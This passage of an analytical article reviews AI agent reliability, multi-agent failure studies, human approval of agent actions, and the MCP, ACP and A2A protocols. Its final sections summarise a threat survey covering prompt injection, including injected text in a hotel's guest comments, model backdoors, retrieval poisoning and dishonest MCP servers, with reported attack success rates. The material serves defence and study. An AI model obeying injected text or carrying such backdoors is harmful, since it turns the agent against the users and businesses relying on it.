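The gap is much smaller in some settings. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) ran agents five times on each of 467 tasks that required long series of dependent calls to other software. The leading models lost only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points between pass^1 and pass^5, while GPT-5.4-mini lost 26.3. A small model may therefore seem to save money in a single round of testing but turn out to be expensive in use. Retrying helps only when a failed attempt does no harm. A correct second attempt doesn't undo a payment already sent to the wrong account.

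*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes consistency in success from consistency in the path an agent takes and in the resources it uses. The scheduling agent might book the right meeting every time but check the calendar first on some days and last on others, or cost ten times as much on Friday as on Monday. pass^k would not measure either difference, though the first would matter to an auditor and the second to a finance department.

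### Why teams of agents fail

Ferrag and colleagues write that multi-agent systems, which divide a job among agents that can check one another's work, "continue to underperform" single agents. They base this on Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* makes a milder claim, that the gains over single agents are often minimal. The review also mentions a counterexample, in which a film-making team of agents running on GPT-4o did better than a single agent using the stronger o1 model.

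The review's figures of five frameworks, 150 tasks and 14 kinds of failure describe how Cemri and colleagues built their classification. They read more than 150 traces, which are full records of a system's run, from those frameworks. By 22 April 2025, six days before the review appeared, the study had grown to seven frameworks and over 200 tasks. In the version at the NeurIPS conference later that year, they report more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks, and the public dataset, *MAD*, contains 1,642. The 14 kinds of failure, in three groups, did not change. Ferrag and colleagues kept the old numbers in the 2026 version of the review.

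In the April 2025 version, the failures fell into the three groups as follows:

| Group | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 41.77% | An agent repeats a step that it has already finished |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.94% | An agent doesn't ask for information that it needs |
| Verification | 21.30% | A checker approves faulty work |

When three annotators first applied the classification to five traces, their agreement was weak, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. After the researchers rewrote the definitions, kappa rose to 0.88. That makes the categories fairly dependable, although the final figure is based on only 15 traces. To label more traces, the researchers used OpenAI's o1 model, which agreed with the human experts at a kappa of 0.77.

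Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair the systems. Clearer roles and a different structure improved ChatDev, which imitates a software company, by up to 15.6%, but many failures remained. They suspect that better models alone won't solve the problem, because even capable people fail in a badly designed organisation. The comparison is plausible, but their evidence comes from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3, so it can't show how many of these failures persist with the models of late 2026.

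The list of failures also depends on how a team is set up. The systems in the study mostly shared a workspace and a coordinator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that keep their information private, as agents from two companies would. Three of the 14 failures, including repeated steps and lost conversation history, don't carry over there. New ones appear, such as an agent never discovering that another agent has the ability the job needs.

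### Human confirmation

One way to limit the damage from an unreliable agent is to have a person approve its actions. Ferrag and colleagues describe two forms of such approval in Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, using the example of an assistant that manages employees' leave.

With user confirmation, the agent pauses before an action and shows the user which function it will call and with what values. The user can only accept or reject the action. After a rejection, the agent stops or makes another plan. Developers choose which actions need approval. For example, an agent can look up an employee's leave balance automatically but need approval to request five days off in July.

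Employee approval can catch a wrong action or date if the mistake is visible on the screen and the employee reads it. It doesn't help when the agent leaves something out, since there is nothing to approve. If the agent looked up the wrong person's balance, the request that follows may look normal. People who approve dozens of correct requests may also stop reading them.

With return of control, the agent returns the proposed action to the company's own application. The employee can correct the dates in a form or add information, and the application then checks the request and carries it out. The application can catch errors that the employee misses, such as a request that exceeds the remaining leave or falls in a period when nobody may be absent. But it enforces only programmed rules, so a request for the wrong week in July will still go through if the employee has enough leave and doesn't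 notice the date.

The review credits these methods with "preserving accuracy, accountability, and user trust" but gives no measurements. A useful test would count how many wrong actions people stop and how many correct ones they reject.

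## Communication protocols and their security

The company in the leave example controls both the agent and the application that receives its requests, so its developers can use any message format. But an agent that books a hotel has to exchange messages with another company's software. A communication protocol sets the rules for these exchanges: what a message contains, how each side learns what the other can do, and what happens when a request fails.

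In the body of their review, Ferrag and colleagues correctly describe MCP as a link between a model and its tools and data, but their abstract wrongly groups it with ACP and A2A as "agent-to-agent collaboration protocols". For example, a hotel's agent would use MCP to read the hotel's booking database, while a traveller's agent would use A2A to ask the hotel's agent for a room.

### MCP

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in late 2024. Until then, developers often wrote separate code to connect each AI application to each outside service, so five applications and ten services could need 50 connectors. With MCP, each application needs one client and each service needs one server, or 15 in total.

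An MCP server is usually a small program in front of a database, a file store or a service such as Slack. It gives the application a list of tools, and the application passes the list to the model. When the model picks a tool, the application sends a request in JSON-RPC, a text format for asking another program to do something. A search for hotel rooms might contain:

```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
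 "params": {"name": "search_rooms",
            "arguments": {"arrival": "2026-12-10", "nights": 2}}}
```

The method is the instruction to run a tool, and the parameters contain the tool's name and the details of the search. The application uses the "id" to match the reply to the request. In the current version, each request also includes the protocol version and the features the application supports.

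Errors come back as numbered codes. A request for a resource that doesn't exist gets -32602, the JSON-RPC code for "invalid parameters", and a version mismatch has its own code. Over the web, a server answers a missing or expired login with HTTP code 401, and a valid login that lacks the right permission with 403. The application can then log in again or ask for wider permission.

Until July 2026, the application and the server opened with a handshake and could then keep a session, in which the server kept track of earlier requests. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) announced that each request now stands alone, so any copy of a server can answer it. If a server needs to keep track of something, such as a room it is holding, it returns an identifier called a handle, which the model includes in its next request. The maintainers found that this works better than a hidden session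 because the model can see the handle and pass it between tools. However, a model that confuses two handles could confirm the wrong room.

According to the list of changes from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, if the connection drops during a reply, the application has to send the request again with a new id. If the server had already booked a room, it can't recognise the repeat from the new id and may book a second one, unless its developer has added a safeguard such as a booking reference that stays the same in both requests.

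The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the specification's fifth release, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). In late November it was still the newest version on the MCP project's own list. MCP now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Since July, the maintainers have had to wait at least twelve months after deprecating a feature before removing it.

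### ACP

IBM Research launched the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) in March 2025 for BeeAI, its platform for running open-source agents. ACP was first meant to connect agents to data and tools, as MCP does, but it soon became a protocol for agents to find each other and delegate work. A BeeAI server ran the agents on a local machine and let other programs reach them through a single web address.

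Programs used ordinary web requests to communicate with ACP agents. A message had one or more parts, each labelled with its content type, and a session could link several messages. Each run of an agent had a status, such as completed or failed, so the program that started it could tell whether to use the result.

ACP was an independent protocol for only about five months. On 29 August, Blair and Segal (2025) announced in *ACP Joins Forces with A2A* that it would merge into A2A and its team would wind down development. Kate Blair, who had overseen ACP at IBM, joined A2A's steering committee, and BeeAI switched to A2A. Two days before the announcement, i-am-bee had made the code repository, *Agent Communication Protocol (ACP)*, read-only. The code is still available, but a developer starting now has little reason to use it.

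The second version of the review appeared six months after the merger, but its comparison table still lists ACP alongside MCP and A2A, so readers could easily mistake ACP for a current alternative.

### A2A

Google launched the Agent2Agent Protocol in April 2025. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card and sends a message, which can contain text, a file, a web address or structured data.

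A2A treats larger jobs as tasks. According to Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, an agent that has delegated a task can look it up, cancel it or subscribe to updates. Agents don't share memory or tools, so A2A uses these operations to keep track of jobs that take hours. A task's status also shows some kinds of failure, such as when the receiving agent rejects the task or needs authorization to continue.

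Version 1.0, the first stable specification, came out in March 2026 and changed much of the vocabulary. The Agentic AI Foundation lists these differences, among others:

| | Earlier versions | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sending work | `tasks/send`, later `message/send` | `SendMessage` |
| Status of a new task | `submitted` | `TASK_STATE_SUBMITTED` |
| Addresses on the Agent Card | One | An ordered list, one for each supported connection type |
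| Type of a message part | A label called `kind` | The name of the field, such as `text` or `data` |

An agent that uses only the old names can't communicate directly with one that uses only the new ones, so version 1.0 includes version negotiation, in which two agents choose a version that both support. Code written from the protocol's 2025 documentation will probably need changes.

Google handed A2A to the Linux Foundation in 2025, founding the new project with Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. In August 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP (*A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack*, 2026). The foundation counts more than 150 supporting organisations, but its named examples are more informative, because a company can support a standard without using it much. Huawei, for example, uses A2A between Celia, the assistant in its operating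 system, and agents inside apps.

### A hotel booking across two protocols

Suppose a traveller wants a quiet room for two nights from 10 December, for at most 150 euros a night. The traveller's agent and the hotel's agent could arrange it as follows:

1. The traveller's agent reads the hotel's Agent Card, which lists room booking among its skills.
2. It calls `SendMessage` through A2A. One part of the message asks for a quiet room in plain words, and another gives the dates and the price limit as structured data.
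3. The hotel's agent opens a task and returns its identifier.
4. Through MCP, the hotel's agent calls `search_rooms`. The server queries the database and returns two quiet rooms, at 130 and 170 euros.
5. The hotel's agent calls `book_room` for the cheaper one. The server needs the guest to accept the cancellation terms, so it returns a result marked `input_required` instead of making the booking.
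6. The hotel's agent passes the question to the traveller's agent through A2A, and the traveller accepts.
7. The hotel's agent repeats the `book_room` call with the answer attached, and the server returns a confirmation number.
8. The hotel's agent marks the task as completed, and the traveller's agent collects the number.

The traveller's agent never accesses the hotel's database directly, so the hotel can replace the database without telling anyone. But the protocols don't prevent either agent from leaving out a detail the other needs, which is a risk in any multi-agent system.

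### The review's security argument

The last of the review's open problems is headed "Vulnerabilities of AI Agents Protocols", but it consists of a single paragraph about MCP. The paragraph relies on one work, an analysis of MCP by Hou and colleagues, and raises four concerns:

- no central authority oversees security;
- there is no standard way to authenticate users and programs;
- logging and debugging tools are weak, which makes failures hard to trace;
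- state can become inconsistent in workflows with many steps.

The authentication claim was already out of date when the review appeared. A month earlier, in the version of 26 March 2025, the protocol's maintainers had added an authorization framework (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2025). It is based on OAuth 2.1, a draft standard that lets a program use someone's account without learning the password. The user logs in through a browser, the login service issues a token, and the program attaches the token to every request. Under the March rules, a user's token identifies that person, and servers must refuse invalid or expired tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

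Ferrag and colleagues would have been more accurate to call the standard optional. The March rules recommend it for connections over the web, but a server can skip it and still comply. Servers on the user's own computer normally get their credentials from the computer's settings instead. Making the standard optional is reasonable because some servers, such as one that offers public train times, have little to protect. A booking server has much more to protect, but its developer can still choose not to use the standard.

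Authorization is still optional under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), but servers and applications that use it now must follow stricter rules. A server must check that each token was issued specifically for it. A hotel's server, for example, must refuse an otherwise valid token issued for a restaurant's server. Applications must name the server they want to reach when they request a token. If the login service identifies itself in its reply, applications must also check that it is the service they chose.

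The current rules also encourage narrow permissions. The hotel's agent might start with a token that only allows it to search for rooms. When it tries to book one, the server rejects the request and specifies the extra permission needed, and the agent can request a new token. This limits the damage if someone steals the first token. However, only an inspection of servers in use would show how many developers follow these requirements.

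The concern that the Model Context Protocol lacks a central authority is partly out of date. Its maintainers adopted a formal governance structure in November 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and a foundation now backs the protocol. These bodies decide what goes into the specification but do not vet every server, so a company that connects its agent to a stranger's server still has to judge whether to trust it.

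The review's concern about logging is still reasonable, because logging remains largely the developer's responsibility. In July 2026 the maintainers deprecated MCP's own logging feature, and they now recommend OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, or a program's ordinary error output. They also described a common way to attach a tracking identifier to requests, which would let an investigator follow a booking from the hotel's agent to the database if the hotel keeps the records.

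The concern about state also had some basis, since the maintainers have replaced sessions with visible handles, mainly to make servers more reliable and easier to run at scale. The change removes the problem of a request reaching a copy of the server that has no record of the session, but it can't keep a long workflow consistent by itself. Another guest may book the last room between the search and the booking, and the hotel's software has to handle that under any protocol.

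The paragraph also leaves out the risks of ACP and A2A. Elsewhere in the review, Ferrag and colleagues credit A2A with "robust enterprise-grade security" but offer no evidence. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) lists signed Agent Cards among the features of version 1.0, which came out almost a year after the review. A signature lets the traveller's agent check who issued a card and whether anyone has altered it, but not whether the hotel will honour the booking.

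### The threat survey

A later survey by Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025), is a better source on security than the April review. They catalogue more than thirty attack techniques. In comparing their survey with earlier ones, they list the April review's limitation as "No systematic analysis of vulnerabilities or attacks". They also criticise Hou and colleagues, the review's only source on protocol security, for not analysing how attackers could abuse the protocol.

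In its second version, "From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents" cites this survey in a passage about evaluating agents in healthcare, but not in the security subsection, where it would be most useful.

The survey divides threats into four domains:

| Domain | What the attacker interferes with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input manipulation | What the agent reads | Prompt injection, in which an agent treats text in a document or web page as an instruction |
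| Model compromise | The model itself | A backdoor, which leaves the model's behaviour normal until a certain trigger appears |
| System and privacy attacks | The data around the model, or private information it may reveal | Retrieval poisoning, which puts false documents into the collection that a RAG system searches |
| Protocol vulnerabilities | The connections between agents and tools, or between agents | A dishonest MCP server that an agent treats as reliable |

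The domains overlap in practice. A malicious server might return text that works as a prompt injection, an attack that would be both a protocol problem and an input problem. The division is still useful because the domains need different defences. A developer can check a server's identity before connecting, but that check doesn't protect against a backdoor in the model.

The survey includes a table of attack success rates from eight studies. Prompt injections that adapt to existing defences succeeded at least 50% of the time. The rate was 90% for retrieval poisoning, 93% for attacks on mobile phone agents through their environment, and at or near 100% for two kinds of backdoor.

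These rates come from separate experiments, so they don't show which threat is the most serious. The backdoor figures, for example, apply once an attacker has tampered with a model, which may be the hardest part. Some of the studies date from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Ferrag and colleagues present the table as evidence of vulnerability to both "input manipulation and protocol exploits", but it supports their concern about manipulated input much better than their concern about protocols, because none of the eight attacks is specific to MCP, ACP or A2A.

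For MCP, the survey proposes research on dynamic trust management and cryptographic provenance tracking. Under dynamic trust management, an agent would keep adjusting how far it trusts a server instead of deciding once. Provenance tracking would give tools and data verifiable records of their origin. The survey also calls for more secure "agentic web interfaces", or websites designed for agents to use, and for groups of agents that can withstand an attack on one member.

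Better trust and provenance would help against impostors, but prompt injection can also arrive through a genuine server. For example, a guest comment in the hotel's database might include text written to influence an AI agent. Even with a valid token and a correct record of origin, the hotel's agent may treat the comment as an instruction. OAuth doesn't prevent this because it controls who may send a request, and the harmful text is in the reply.

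A developer can limit the consequences. An agent that only needs to search for rooms shouldn't have a token that lets it cancel bookings, and a person can confirm actions that are expensive or hard to undo. Since March 2025, MCP servers have been able to label tools as read-only or destructive, which helps an application decide when to ask for confirmation. But the server supplies these labels itself, so an application shouldn't rely on them unless it trusts the server.
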